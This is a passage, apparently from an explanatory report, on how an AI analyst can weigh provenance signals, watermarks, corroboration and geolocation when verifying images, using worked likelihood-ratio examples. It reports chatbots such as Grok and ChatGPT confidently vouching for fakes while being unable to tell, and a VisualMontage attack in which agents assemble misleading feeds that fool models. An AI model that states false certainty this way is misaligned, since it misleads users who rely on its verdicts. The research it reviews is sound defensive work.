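Suppose an authentic photo shows a police officer beating a demonstrator. Somebody who wants to discredit it uses an AI editing tool to erase a piece of litter from the pavement. The tool signs the new file and correctly records that AI modified it. A checker that displays only "modified with AI" is also correct, but many people will conclude that the beating never happened.

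It matters which part of the picture was edited. A manifest can record the edit's location, and a checker can also display a small copy of the original. Anyone who sees that the edit covered the litter and not the officer can dismiss the objection. Young and colleagues recommend that checking sites show both the location and the copy, and that platforms let users download the complete manifest. A watermark alone is less helpful. Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* explains that a SynthID mark means Google's AI created or edited "all or part" of an image or video. For images, the public SynthID checker reports only whether a mark exists, but for video and audio it shows which segments carry one.

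Like a detector's flag, a mark can be strong evidence that AI processed the file but much weaker evidence that the picture is deceptive. Suppose, with invented figures, that a mark appears on half of the deceptive pictures and on 10% of the truthful ones, because people brightened or cropped them with AI. The mark then has a likelihood ratio of 5, so finding it raises a 10% probability of deception to 36%.

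Someone can also do the opposite and give a synthetic picture credentials that present it as a camera photo. A validator with an up-to-date trust list will catch this if somebody has reported that the signer's certificate was stolen or misused. Until then, the false manifest may pass every check.

In a cruder version, someone changes the date in a photo's ordinary metadata so that a picture of a current event seems to come from an old one. This fools only a checker that displays unsigned metadata. Young and colleagues worry that some laws will push platforms to display such metadata by requiring them to show any provenance data in a widely adopted format.

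An accurate result can also mislead if it comes from a different file. Someone can use AI to closely imitate an authentic photo, run the imitation through a checker, and publish the result as proof that the original is fake. An analyst that receives such a result should first check that the tested file is the disputed one.

### What the public can check in late 2026

OpenAI began attaching C2PA manifests to its images in 2024. On May 19, 2026, it added SynthID watermarks in partnership with Google and previewed a public checker (OpenAI, *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem*, 2026). On July 31 it extended the watermark and the checker to supported audio. It also gave developers API access, so an AI analyst can run the check itself. On October 5 it announced that it was extending the work to text in the European Union, to comply with EU law. The checker now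 takes images, audio files and PDFs.

The checker detects only OpenAI's signals. If it finds one, the file came out of an OpenAI tool, but it may have started as an ordinary photo. According to OpenAI's help page, a signal doesn't confirm that the content is accurate, unedited or in the right context. If the checker finds no signal, the result is inconclusive. The image may predate the signals or come from a product that doesn't add them. Someone may have stripped the metadata or edited the image heavily enough to degrade the watermark. An audio clip may be too short for detection.

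Google first put SynthID checks into its Gemini app, then added them in May 2026 to Search, where users can ask about a picture with tools such as Lens. It said Chrome would follow within weeks. Search Engine Journal reported at the time that Google was also adding checks for C2PA manifests. In October, Google opened a separate website, SynthID Detector, to anyone who signs in. According to Rijo, Google counts about a million verification requests a day.

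SynthID Detector finds marks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the South Korean company Kakao. *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally* (Romero, 2026) reports that the detector will "soon" work with Apple's models too. The site carries the warning "This is not a general AI detector". Google also concedes that in very rare cases the system reports a mark in media that never had one, and advises users to gather other evidence too. The terms of use ban bulk checking by software, so an AI analyst that handles many files can't send them all there.

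As with detectors, attackers can learn from a public checker's answers. Young and colleagues recommend extra safeguards, such as using several watermarks or separate keys, before a company opens a checker to everyone.

These checkers cover a growing share of commercial generators but still leave large gaps. People can run openly available models on their own computers, and Young and colleagues expect malicious media from such models to carry no signals. If an analyst checks a picture with both companies' tools and finds nothing, that is little evidence that the picture is authentic.

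### Signatures from cameras and phones

Camera and phone makers use C2PA to show that a picture was taken with a camera rather than generated by AI. Some Leica, Canon and Nikon cameras can sign photos, and Google's Pixel 10 signs every photo taken with its built-in camera app. 9to5Google reported in May 2026 that Google was bringing video signing to the Pixel 8 and later models.

A user's device is harder to protect than a server in a data centre. Young and colleagues think the problem is fairly tractable on current phones, which keep apps separate and can report whether the signing software has been tampered with. It is hard on personal computers, whose owners can change any program. They don't think an offline camera can support high-confidence results unless it has a secure chip that protects the signing process. A newer version of the standard, 2.3, lets certificates record how secure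 the signing device was, so a validator could treat files from a weakly protected camera with more caution.

On August 27, 2025, Nikon released software that let its Z6III camera sign photos. The photographer Adam Horshack found a flaw that made the camera sign a picture it hadn't taken, and later got it to sign an AI-generated image of a pug flying a plane. Nikon confirmed the problem on September 4, suspended the signing service and then revoked every certificate it had issued for the service. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) quotes Nikon's email telling users that the credentials on their photos "cannot be used as proof of provenance".

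Revoking the certificates didn't fully solve the problem. Cameras that hadn't connected to Nikon's service since the suspension could go on signing. Validators could check for revocation, but the available tools didn't by default, so Horshack's images passed unless he forced the check. heise online's *Photo news* noted that other checking sites also went on accepting them.

An analyst should therefore make sure that its validator checks for revocation. Nikon's decision invalidated the signatures on genuine photos from those weeks as well as the one on the pug image, so a revoked certificate removes the support that the signature gave a picture but isn't evidence that the picture is fake.

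The worked example of the minister who may have hit a protester shows how much a camera signature can add. If the event happened, a real recording had a 0.3 chance of getting out. With the chance of a fabricated video at 0.1, an ordinary video had a likelihood ratio of 3.7. Suppose that 5% of real recordings carry a valid camera manifest, and that forgers obtain one for 1% of their fakes. A signed video would then be rare, but it would have a likelihood ratio of about 16, enough to raise a 10% prior to 64%.

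If forgers can get a valid manifest as often as honest people have one, the ratio drops to about 4, hardly better than for an unsigned video. The mathematics behind the signature is equally sound in both cases, but the signature's value depends on how rarely forgers can get one, and a flaw like Nikon's can suddenly change that.

### The marking laws

Since August 2, 2026, the EU's AI Act has required providers of newly released generative systems to mark text, image, audio and video output in a machine-readable form. Systems already on the market had until December 2 to comply (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026), so the duty now covers them too.

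The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026) puts the EU's maximum fine for unmarked AI content at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. It also reports that officials are still drafting common technical standards, which leaves companies unsure how to mark some content. Tools that only assist with editing and don't substantially change the material are exempt. This exemption should reduce the number of truthful photos with an AI mark, but it also means that a missing mark won't prove that nobody used AI.

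California's AI Transparency Act took effect on the same day in August. According to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026), providers must put a hidden disclosure in AI-generated images, video and audio, offer users a visible one, and supply a free public detection tool. The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2025) limits these duties to systems with more than a million monthly visitors or users. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative* describes a bill, still pending in August, that would remove the size threshold.

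From January 1, 2027, large online platforms will also have to keep provenance data where technically feasible and let users inspect it, so less metadata should disappear on upload. From the same date, sites that host generative models won't be allowed to knowingly offer ones that leave out the disclosures. From January 1, 2028, makers of new cameras, phones and recorders for sale in the state must give users the option to add provenance data.

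California's law requires disclosures that are "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", as far as that is technically feasible. Young and colleagues say it isn't feasible. Novices can remove visible marks, and sophisticated attackers can remove even the best invisible ones. Such laws will probably make disclosures more common on ordinary AI pictures, but they can't do much about copies of open models that people have already downloaded.

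### What it means to find nothing

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 30% chance that an image is synthetic, runs every check it has and finds no signal. Let *s* be the share of synthetic images of this kind that still carry a signal the analyst's tools can read, and assume for now that authentic images carry none. An authentic image then always comes back clean, and a synthetic one does so with probability 1 − *s*. So the likelihood ratio of finding nothing is simply 1 − *s*:

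odds after finding nothing = odds before × (1 − *s*)

A 30% probability that an image is synthetic is odds of 3 to 7. If half of synthetic images still carry a signal, finding none lowers the odds to 1.5 to 7, or about 18%. If only a tenth do, finding none lowers the odds to 2.7 to 7, or about 28%.

| Share still carrying a readable signal | From 16.3% | From 30% | From 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15% | 28% | 47% |
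| 50% | 9% | 18% | 33% |
| 90% | 2% | 4% | 9% |

The share depends on both the images and the analyst's tools. If a checker can read marks from the generators that made a fifth of the synthetic images in circulation, and half of those images still have their marks, *s* is only 10%.

What a missing signal proves also depends on who made the image. Most people who generate pictures have no reason to hide it, and when the signal disappears, it is usually by accident. Someone who wants to deceive can choose a generator that doesn't mark its output, remove the marks, or make several versions and publish one with no detectable mark. The marks may also disappear even if no one deliberately removes them, because a fake that spreads widely passes through many uploads and screenshots. The Vance spoof, which may have begun as an open joke, lost its label when it moved from TikTok to X.

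Suppose that deceivers make a fifth of all synthetic images, and that 10% of their images carry a readable signal, compared with 60% of everyone else's. Overall, 50% of synthetic images then carry one. An analyst thinks there is a 30% chance that a suspicious image of a politician is synthetic, and it finds no signal. If it uses the 50% average, it will lower its estimate to 18%. But if the image is synthetic, a deceiver almost certainly made it, so the analyst should use the 10% rate, which lowers the estimate only to 28%.

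Marking laws could make this mistake worse, because it becomes more tempting to treat an unmarked file as real as honest companies mark their output more reliably. If the laws raise the average share of synthetic files that are marked to 80% but leave deceivers' share at 10%, an analyst that uses the average will put the probability that an unmarked file is synthetic at 8% when it should still be 28%.

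The images that reach an analyst are also a selected group. When a picture carries a clear AI signal, a platform may label it or another user may point it out, so nobody needs to ask about it. The pictures still in dispute are therefore more likely to lack a signal.

A missing camera signature normally shouldn't increase suspicion much. If 5% of authentic photos carry a readable camera signature and synthetic ones never do, finding none raises a 30% probability that a photo is synthetic to only 31%. An exception is a source that signs nearly everything. If a news agency signs 95% of its photos and supplies its files directly, an unsigned photo offered under its name warrants close scrutiny, because the same calculation raises the probability from 30% to 90%. This doesn't apply to a copy from social media, since the upload may have removed the signature.

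Authentic footage from poor or dangerous places is especially likely to have no signature. Few phones sign their recordings, and those that do are recent models many people can't afford. The most secure signing services need an internet connection, which may be unreliable or cut off. Somebody who films soldiers shooting at a crowd may also have good reason not to attach the time, place or anything else that could reveal their own identity. The file may then pass through several messaging apps before a journalist sees it.

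Young and colleagues fear that as signed media becomes more common, people will grow more sceptical of unsigned media, including citizens' recordings of atrocities. They suggest that analysts may need to assess such recordings using their context or other forensic evidence.

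## When does corroboration add real evidence?

If a recording carries no signature and the detectors disagree about it, an analyst can still look for corroboration, which is other evidence for the same claim, such as a second video, a satellite picture or an official log. Corroboration can be stronger than anything in the file, because a forger controls the file but rarely controls what other people and instruments recorded. But it adds nothing if all of it comes from the same file the analyst is trying to check.

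### The checks investigators make

Investigators have a fairly settled routine for verification. *A Beginner's Guide to Social Media Verification* (2021), from Bellingcat, a group that investigates using publicly available material, starts with whether an item is original. It then covers who posted it, where and when it was recorded, and why. An Amnesty International checklist, which the training site Advocacy Assembly reproduces, adds a search for corroborating evidence.

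The search for the earliest copy comes first because it is quick and can settle the matter. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, a TikTok video seemed to show panic buyers queuing at an Aldi supermarket in Haarlem, the Netherlands. Bellingcat ran a still through Bing's reverse image search and found the same scene in a 2011 YouTube video, whose title described a special sale in Kiel, Germany. In the Bellingcat training handout *Verifying Videos and Images*, Toler advises looking for a picture's first source rather than its most popular one.

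Finding an older copy of footage disproves the claim that it is new, but finding none proves much less, because the original may be on a closed platform or AI may have only just generated the footage.

The uploader's other posts often explain what a clip is. When the container ship Ever Given blocked the Suez Canal in 2021, people shared a video of a container with chairs inside as evidence of child trafficking aboard. The clip showed a TikTok username, and Bellingcat found that the account mostly posted mining machinery and that the "container" was an underground refuge chamber from a company whose name was on its door. Sometimes the uploader also has to supply the original file. Bellingcat's *Advanced Guide on Verifying Video Content* (2017) says that some videos may be nearly impossible to verify without it.

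An investigator establishes the place by matching fixed features, such as a roofline or a road junction, to a satellite image or another photo. Toler suggests using shadows, weather and temporary details to establish the time. If a two-metre post casts a two-metre shadow, the sun was 45 degrees above the horizon, which happens at most twice a day at any one place.

Footage from other angles can also add evidence. For one attack in the Syrian war, WITNESS lists four separate sources that shared videos from the site, including the White Helmets rescue group. Videos from several sources may still come from one camera, because people also share each other's clips. Two recordings are more convincing when they match on a detail nobody would think to coordinate, such as a van that crosses both frames at the right moments.

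The last check is to compare the claim with records that nobody made to support it. PITG's *The Need for an OSINT Protocol for Journalists* (2026), a blog post, recommends Flightradar24 and MarineTraffic for following military aircraft and ships, and a munitions database for identifying weapons in footage. Satellite images can confirm that a building collapsed, but usually not who was standing in front of it. It also matters who keeps an official log, since a police force's log is weak corroboration for that force's own account.

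Failing to find a second video is weak evidence against an event that was unlikely to be filmed or shared. The UN human rights office's *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* explains why some people hardly appear in online footage. Women may share a phone with male relatives, rural areas may have poor connections, and sexual violence often happens in private. Suppose there is a 90% chance that an attack on a remote village would leave no findable second video. Finding none then lowers a 10% probability that the attack happened only to about 9%. Finding no other footage would be much stronger evidence at the press event where a reporter accused Corey Lewandowski, because more than 100 reporters and cameras were present.

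OHCHR also wants investigators to be able to explain the steps they took, or didn't take. An AI analyst should likewise record which searches it ran, because "no corroboration found" means little if it tried only one query in English.

### What models can now do with place and time

Geolocation is the check at which models have become most impressive. In *GeoGuesser Bench*, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) let 23 models look around and move through Street View panoramas. Some of the locations came from championship rounds of GeoGuessr, a game in which players guess where a panorama is. On those rounds, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, averaged 4,352 points out of 5,000, while the better of the two finalists averaged 4,770. Missing by about 207 km every time would earn the model's score, and missing by about 70 km would earn the finalist's. The conditions differed, since the players had one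 minute and a map, while the models had up to 40 steps and no map.

More detailed questions were much harder. The five models best at naming places got the country right on 22 to 24 of 27 questions, but the street on only 3 to 5 of 11. When a question required finding, reading or counting something outside the first view, no model scored above 35%. This is a serious weakness because investigators often confirm a location by finding one particular sign.

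Web access didn't reliably help. It raised the scores of 7 of 13 models on the championship rounds and of 4 on the other locations. Gemini 3.5 Flash, which spent its steps searching, scored zero in all 42 championship rounds.

Across all models, nearly half of the attempts at those rounds scored zero, mostly because the model ran out of steps or declined to answer. Declining is a mistake in a game where any guess earns points, but it may be the right choice for an analyst. GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.3 often declined, but were accurate when they did answer.

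In *Where or Who?*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on single photos. Gemini 3.8 Flash named the right country for 66% of street-level photos and placed 24% of a set of Flickr photos within a kilometre of where they were taken. GPT-6.1 Sol managed 58% and 17%. Specialised systems had scored higher on both sets, but fell behind these two models once the researchers removed the test photographers' other pictures from the data the systems drew on.

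Location errors can be very large, even when a model is usually accurate. In *GeoAgent* (2026), another Street View test, Gemini 3.0 Flash had a median error of 5 km, compared with 996 km for the human reference, but its average error was more than 900 km. Half of its guesses were within about 5 km and some were probably on the wrong continent, so a good median gives little assurance to someone checking a single photo.

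For example, a 2025 Bellingcat test, described in GIJN's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation*, included an image of a beach hotel in Noordwijk, in the Netherlands, with a Ferris wheel behind the dunes. Many older models answered Scheveningen, a Dutch resort whose Ferris wheel stands on a pier. Two versions of GPT-5 answered France, and only Google's AI Mode was correct. These models are out of date, but a conspicuous clue that fits several places can still mislead their successors.

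An analyst can turn a model's location guess into a likelihood ratio. Suppose a caption places a video in Lisbon, and a model given only the frames identifies the right city half the time, as Gemini did in *GeoAgent*, and outputs "Lisbon" for 2% of videos from elsewhere. If it outputs "Lisbon" for this video, the ratio in favour of the caption is 25. If the likely alternative is old footage from a similar Portuguese city, the false "Lisbon" rate might be 15%, which lowers the ratio to 3.3. If the model outputs another city, that counts against the caption by a factor of only about 2. These ratios assume that the model had no access to the caption, since accompanying text can override the visual evidence.

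Recognising a type of place is also different from verifying a specific location. Georgia Tech's *Researchers Use GeoGuessr Champion to Test Geolocation Accuracy in VLMs* describes how the reigning champion, Casapu, narrows down a picture's location by roads and electricity poles, then by vegetation and architecture. An image generator can reproduce typical Galician trees and poles, so a synthetic picture may look like Galicia to both a champion and a model. The generator is much less likely to get the order of the shops on a real street right. But checking the shops won't expose a fake made by animating a real photo of the street, as Liang and colleagues did for their crisis clips, because every detail of the place is correct even though the event is invented.

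*NewsRECON* (2026) presents a method that uses retrieved news articles to estimate when and where news photos were taken. Any such method inherits the articles' mistakes, so its answer isn't independent of the articles.

*A Multi-Agent Feedback System for Detecting and Describing News Events* (2026) describes a chain of agents that looks for news events in satellite images. One agent extracts a place and a timeline from a news article. Software converts the place to coordinates and fetches images for those dates. A second agent then compares the images with the article and decides whether the event is visible. If it isn't, the system tries another location.

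Searching repeatedly for images of an event is a sensible way to find pictures if it happened, but it has two problems as a test of whether it did. First, the agent knows what it is supposed to see, and *Naming places makes AI models fabricate disaster damage* (2026) suggests that such cues can lead models to report damage that isn't there. Second, each try gives the agent another chance to be wrong. If it wrongly sees the event in 10% of unrelated images, five tries give a 41% chance of at least one false confirmation. An analyst should settle the location and date before searching, and have a model describe the images without telling it the claim.

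### Why independence decides the matter

Suppose three outlets report an event. Each would report it with probability 0.5 if it happened and 0.1 if it didn't, so one report has a likelihood ratio of 5. If the outlets worked independently, the probabilities multiply:

0.5³ / 0.1³ = 0.125 / 0.001 = 125

If all three reports copied one clip, the second and third appear whenever the first does, so the ratio is 0.5/0.1, or 5, the same as for a single report.

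Usually the analyst doesn't know which of these is true. Let *s* be the chance that the three reports share a source. The ratio is then:

likelihood ratio = [0.5*s* + 0.125(1 − *s*)] / [0.1*s* + 0.001(1 − *s*)]

| Chance of a shared source | Likelihood ratio | From a 10% prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 125 | 93% |
| 1% | 65 | 88% |
| 5% | 24 | 73% |
| 20% | 9.6 | 52% |
| 50% | 6.2 | 41% |
| 100% | 5 | 36% |

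A 20% chance that three outlets copied the same source removes most of the evidential value of their agreement. The likelihood ratio falls well below 100, even though the reports are probably independent. If the event didn't happen, three independent outlets would all wrongly report it only once in 1,000 times, while three outlets relying on a shared source would do so once in ten. So when all three reports are false, they nearly always have a common source.

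Collecting more reports doesn't solve this. With the same 20% chance that the outlets share a source, the likelihood ratio is about 10.7 for two matching reports, 9.6 for three, and 5.0 for ten. Independent outlets would each report a real event only half the time in this example, so ten reports from ten outlets suggest copying. The numbers depend on the invented probabilities, but an analyst would be wrong to treat "dozens of sites confirm it" as overwhelming evidence.

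Tracing the reports to their sources helps more. Suppose the analyst establishes that two of the three outlets copied the same clip, while the third had its own reporter at the scene. It now has two independent sources, each with a likelihood ratio of 5, for a combined ratio of 25. That raises a 10% prior to 74%, compared with 52% when the analyst had three reports and a 20% suspicion that they all came from one source.

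Two articles with the same misspelled name probably share a source, and so do two clips with identical frames but different crops. A report is more likely to be independent if it includes a detail that the clip doesn't show and the analyst can check, such as the name of a witness who will talk. Outlets that didn't copy each other can still share a source, such as a single police statement.

### Circular and manufactured support

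Circular reporting happens when somebody repeats a claim and others cite the repetition as confirmation. Papadopoulos and colleagues describe a similar case. A post on X mocked students at Columbia University for misspelling "Palestine", but the photo was taken at the University of Ottawa, as a Community Note pointed out. Their search found an article, from a site with a poor record for accuracy, that also said Columbia students couldn't spell the word, and their classifier judged the post correct.

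It is unclear whether the article's writer got the claim from that post or from another copy of the picture, but nothing in the article suggested that the writer had checked where the photo came from. An analyst can catch many such cases by asking how each author could have known what they reported.

A forger can now generate supporting material on purpose, such as three articles in different styles on three new websites, whereas honest copying is limited by what people choose to repeat. Suppose there is a 1% chance that somebody fabricates a full set of three reports, whether or not the event happened, and that the outlets are otherwise independent. The ratio falls from 125 to about 12. It falls this far because a 1% chance of fabrication is ten times the 1-in-1,000 chance of three independent mistakes.

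A second camera angle is also weaker evidence if the same forger could have made both videos. Suppose that if an event happened and one person published a video of it, there is a 60% chance that a second person did too. If the event didn't happen and the first video is fake, suppose there is a 10% chance that an unconnected forger published a second fake. The second video then has a likelihood ratio of 6. But the forger who made the first video can easily make another, and if half of such forgers do, the ratio is only 1.2.

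A second angle posted the same day by an unknown account therefore adds little evidence by itself. It adds much more if the person who posted it has a long history of posting from that town and can supply the original file and footage from the minutes before and after the event. This still isn't proof, because an old account can be bought or hacked.

### How much retrieved evidence helps a machine

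Papadopoulos and colleagues also measured how much the passages from their search pipeline help. Their dataset, X-POSE, has 2,881 factually correct posts and 2,823 misleading ones from 2017 to 2025, labeled according to Community Notes verdicts. X-POSE leaves out AI-generated images, so the results don't show how well the method handles them.

The final classifier, TRENT, compares the picture with the retrieved passages, the post's text with the same passages, and the text with the picture. For each comparison, it receives a list of numbers representing each side, plus the differences and products of those numbers, which help it detect agreement and contradiction. Earlier systems often compared pictures only with evidence from image search and text only with evidence from text search, so they could miss a contradiction between the picture and an article found through text search.

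The general-purpose models received the same posts and passages. The scores below are macro-F1, which gives correct and misleading posts equal weight. Guessing would score about 50. The last column covers the 120 test posts where at least 90% of raters found the Community Note helpful, so their labels are probably more reliable.

| System | All 557 test posts | Posts with high agreement |
|---|---|---|
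| TRENT | 63.1 | 70.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 61.3 | 64.9 |
| Gemma 4 | 60.9 | 68.3 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 57.7 | 64.9 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 57.5 | 57.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.2 | 65.4 |

TRENT is a tiny model that processed all the test posts in under a second, while Gemini 3 Flash took up to 56 minutes. But its lead over Gemini was about ten posts, which could be luck. It also had the advantage of training on thousands of similar posts, and the test didn't include the most capable models of late 2026. Every system did poorly even when given the evidence, which may be the more important result.

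The researchers then removed parts of TRENT's input to see what mattered:

| What they removed | All test posts | Posts with high agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 63.1 | 70.8 |
| The picture | 57.6 | 58.3 |
| All web evidence | 59.2 | 63.3 |
| Passages found by text search | 59.5 | 68.3 |
| Passages found by image search | 61.8 | 64.0 |
| The filter against unreliable sites | 61.4 | 68.2 |

Web evidence added about 4 points overall and 7 or 8 on the posts with high agreement. The researchers' conclusion that losing the image-search passages hurts more than losing the text-search ones holds only for the high-agreement posts. On the whole test set, losing the text-search passages hurts more. Neither ranking is secure, because the high-agreement group has 120 posts and a difference of 4 points there is about five posts.

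When the researchers allowed only articles older than the post, TRENT's score fell from 63.1 to 62.2, a loss of 0.9 points when all the web evidence together had added only about 4. When they also trained TRENT on older posts and tested it on posts from January to April 2025, it scored 60.1. This second test is closest to checking breaking news, when people most want an answer and the analyst has the least corroboration.

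### Authentic pictures that add up to a false story

An analyst might check every picture in a set, find each one authentic and correctly captioned, and still reach a false conclusion. Hu, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested this in *VisualMontage*. In their example, one photo of a flood shows residents waiting and the next shows a rescue boat leaving. Together, the photos suggest that rescuers abandoned the residents, because the attacker has left out the evacuation that happened in between.

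The researchers started with 61 real videos and wrote 544 claims that the videos contradict. For each claim, a team of AI agents built a misleading feed:

1. One agent planned a story that would suggest the claim.
2. Another picked and ordered 5 to 12 frames from the video.
3. A third wrote captions that described only what was visible, or left some frames without one.
4. A fourth reviewed the work and rejected unfaithful captions, as well as posts that would make the claim convincing on their own.

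The posts then appeared under several account names, all controlled by the attacker. Twelve models saw the feed and judged whether the claim was true. On average, the six proprietary models accepted the false claim 62% of the time and the six open-weight models 69%. Claude Haiku 5.5 had the lowest acceptance rate of the proprietary models at 49%, compared with 62% for GPT-6 Sol and 64% for Claude Sonnet 5.5.

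When the researchers instead sampled frames from across the whole video, the average was below 10%, whether the frames were in order or shuffled. So nearly all of the effect came from how the attacker selected and arranged the frames. An attacker who can choose from dozens of frames will often find a few that suit a false claim, so the existence of such frames is poor evidence for the claim. The different account names make the posts in the feed look like they came from several witnesses, when one person chose them all.

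In one set of tests, a model that checked images one at a time could barely tell malicious feeds from harmless ones. It ranked a malicious feed above a harmless one 51% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Adding each image's caption made no difference. When the model saw the full sequence, the figure rose to 63%, but at the chosen threshold the model caught only 21% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 10% of the harmless feeds.

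A majority vote over five answers to the same feed was about as bad as a single answer. A second model acting as judge did better, but even the best combination accepted about 35% of the false claims. In a smaller study, giving the judge the first model's confidence and reasons along with its verdict slightly reduced the number of false claims the judge accepted, compared with giving it the verdict alone. But it raised the share that the judge accepted with high confidence from 31% to 68%.

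This is circular reporting among models. The judge had the same feed as the first model, so the first model's report added no new observations, however well argued. An analyst made of several agents should count them as one source unless they looked at different evidence.

These attacks are simulations, and the models had only the feed. An analyst that can search can defend itself better by finding the full video and checking what happened between the frames. It could also ask what it would expect to see if the claim were false. If rescuers had evacuated the residents, there should be pictures of people in boats, but the absence of such pictures from a feed of eight posts is only weak evidence that no evacuation happened.

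### When the picture doesn't matter

When a claim doesn't depend on a picture, an analyst can waste effort checking the picture or let it distort the verdict. *Is a Picture Worth a Thousand Words?* (2026) tested this on written claims from the fact-checking sites PolitiFact and Snopes. Four models used the text evidence that professional fact-checkers had used to judge whether each claim was supported, refuted or impossible to settle. Some runs added a picture from the fact-check, and others added one that a search system had chosen.

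| Model | Text only | With the fact-checkers' picture | With a retrieved picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.2% | 63.5% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.7% | 62.0% | 59.6% |
| Qwen2-VL | 50.9% | 50.6% | 49.0% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 49.6% | 46.2% | 41.2% |

Adding a picture lowered the accuracy of all four models, although most of the drops with the fact-checkers' picture were tiny. In a separate set of claims, adding a picture corrected 51 of GPT-4o's verdicts and made 61 correct ones wrong. Two people judged 80 of these 112 pictures unnecessary because they repeated the text or showed something irrelevant, such as a portrait of the person concerned. Unnecessary pictures were significantly more common among the verdicts that got worse than among those that improved.

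In one case, only a still from *The Simpsons* could support the claim that Mayor Quimby, while in the Bahamas, says he has cancelled a trip there because of an epidemic. The text evidence was about a real mayor's holiday in Mexico. By contrast, a photo of cows doesn't help decide whether 2,500 dairy cattle produce as much waste as a city of 411,000 people.

These results don't contradict the finding that TRENT got much worse without the picture. In X-POSE, the picture is part of the post being judged, and the question is often whether it shows what the text says. With the PolitiFact and Snopes claims, the picture is one more piece of evidence for judging a written statement. The four models are also old, and newer ones may be less easily distracted.

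To address this, the researchers split the work between two models. The first produces an explanation of whether the picture adds anything to the text, and the second uses that explanation and all the evidence to give a verdict. This raised accuracy from 56.3% to 61.2% with the fact-checkers' evidence, and from 47.7% to 54.6% with retrieved evidence. Deleting the pictures that the first model labelled unnecessary helped much less, reaching 57.4% and 49.2%. An analyst may therefore do better to keep a doubtful picture and note what it could show about the claim than to discard it at the start.

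## How have AI fact-checks of images and videos failed in practice?

Since 2025, journalists have documented many wrong answers from chatbots about pictures. In some cases, the model misread the picture. In others, the evidence was available, but the model either didn't look for it or found the wrong thing. The model often also stated its answer with far more confidence than was justified. Reporters mostly write about wrong answers, so these cases show how chatbots fail but not how often.

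### Fakes that chatbots accepted

*AI Fools Itself* (Chomnalez and Marchl, 2026) reports a NewsGuard test of whether three chatbots could recognize AI-generated videos. The researchers used Sora, OpenAI's video generator, to make 20 videos of claims that NewsGuard had already found to be false. They also used a free online tool to make copies without the moving logo that Sora stamps on its videos. They uploaded both versions to the chatbots and asked "is this real" and "is this AI-generated" about each video.

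| Chatbot | Missed, logo removed | Missed, logo visible | Admitted it can't detect AI content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 95% | 30% | 13% |
| ChatGPT | 92.5% | 7.5% | 2.5% |
| Gemini | 78% | none | 10% |

The chatbots did much better when they could see the logo, but reading a label takes much less skill than spotting a fake. Even with the logo visible, Grok described a video about Pakistan supposedly sending fighter jets to Iran as a segment from "Sora News", which doesn't exist.

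Chomnalez and Marchl counted a refusal to answer as a miss, the same as a false assurance, because neither tells the user that the video is fake. But a refusal does much less harm. Every video in the test was fake, so a chatbot that called everything AI-generated would have scored perfectly. Still, the results show that these chatbots' failure to flag a video was weak evidence that it was authentic. Even if Gemini never flagged an authentic video, its failure to flag a video would favour authenticity by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.3. For Grok, the ratio would be 1.05.

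An OpenAI spokesperson, Niko Felix, acknowledged that ChatGPT can't determine whether content is AI-generated, but didn't explain why it so rarely tells users this. For example, when asked about a Sora video claiming that British phones now come with a digital ID installed, ChatGPT answered, "The video does not appear to be AI-generated." Answering as if it could tell was a more serious failure than the limitation itself. Google replied that it had only announced verification for content made with its own AI. xAI, which makes Grok, didn't respond.

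Chatbots have also failed to recognise pictures from their own company's generator. The news agency AFP's *AI's blind spot* describes a picture that seemed to show Elizaldy Co, a former Philippine lawmaker wanted in a corruption case, in Portugal. People looking for Co asked Google's AI Mode whether the picture was real, and it said the picture was authentic. The picture had more than a million views by the time AFP tracked down its creator, a web developer who had made it "for fun" with Google's image generator, Nano Banana. In a similar case, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot both accepted as real a Gemini-made picture of a protest in Pakistan-administered Kashmir.

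A chatbot can fail to recognize a picture made with its own company's tools because it doesn't remember what other users generated. Salamon and colleagues found that models did not do significantly better on their own company's portraits. A chatbot can identify such a picture by an invisible watermark if it has a tool to check for one. In a small extra test by Chomnalez and Marchl, Gemini correctly identified all five Nano Banana Pro images, even after they had removed the visible watermarks. AI Mode apparently didn't check the picture of Co for an invisible watermark, and Google didn't add SynthID checks to Search until May 2026.

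### Two pictures from September 2026

On September 24, 2026, President Trump hosted a state dinner for the Chinese leader Xi Jinping. The next morning, a photo was circulating in which Elon Musk seemed to balance cutlery on a finger at the table. For *If You Ask Grok, Elon Musk Acted Like a Jackass*, a report for the technology site Gizmodo, Novak (2026) asked Grok whether the photo was real. Grok answered yes, and after several more questions it still answered, "Yes, I'm sure it's real". Somebody had altered a photo by Kevin Dietsch of Getty Images, and the original was available online.

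Grok's reasoning was more flawed than its visual analysis. It relied on the people, clothing, room and moment all matching the documented event. They did match, but an altered copy of a real photo keeps nearly everything in the original, so those details would match about equally well whether or not the picture was altered, which makes their likelihood ratio close to 1. Grok treated evidence that the dinner took place as proof that the photo was authentic. Comparing the picture with the agency's version would have shown whether it was altered.

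ChatGPT and Gemini both identified the picture as fake, and Gemini pointed out that the fork and spoon were warped and fused together. Copilot replied that there wasn't enough evidence either way. That was a much better answer than Grok's, though Copilot could have given a firmer one by quickly searching for the original.

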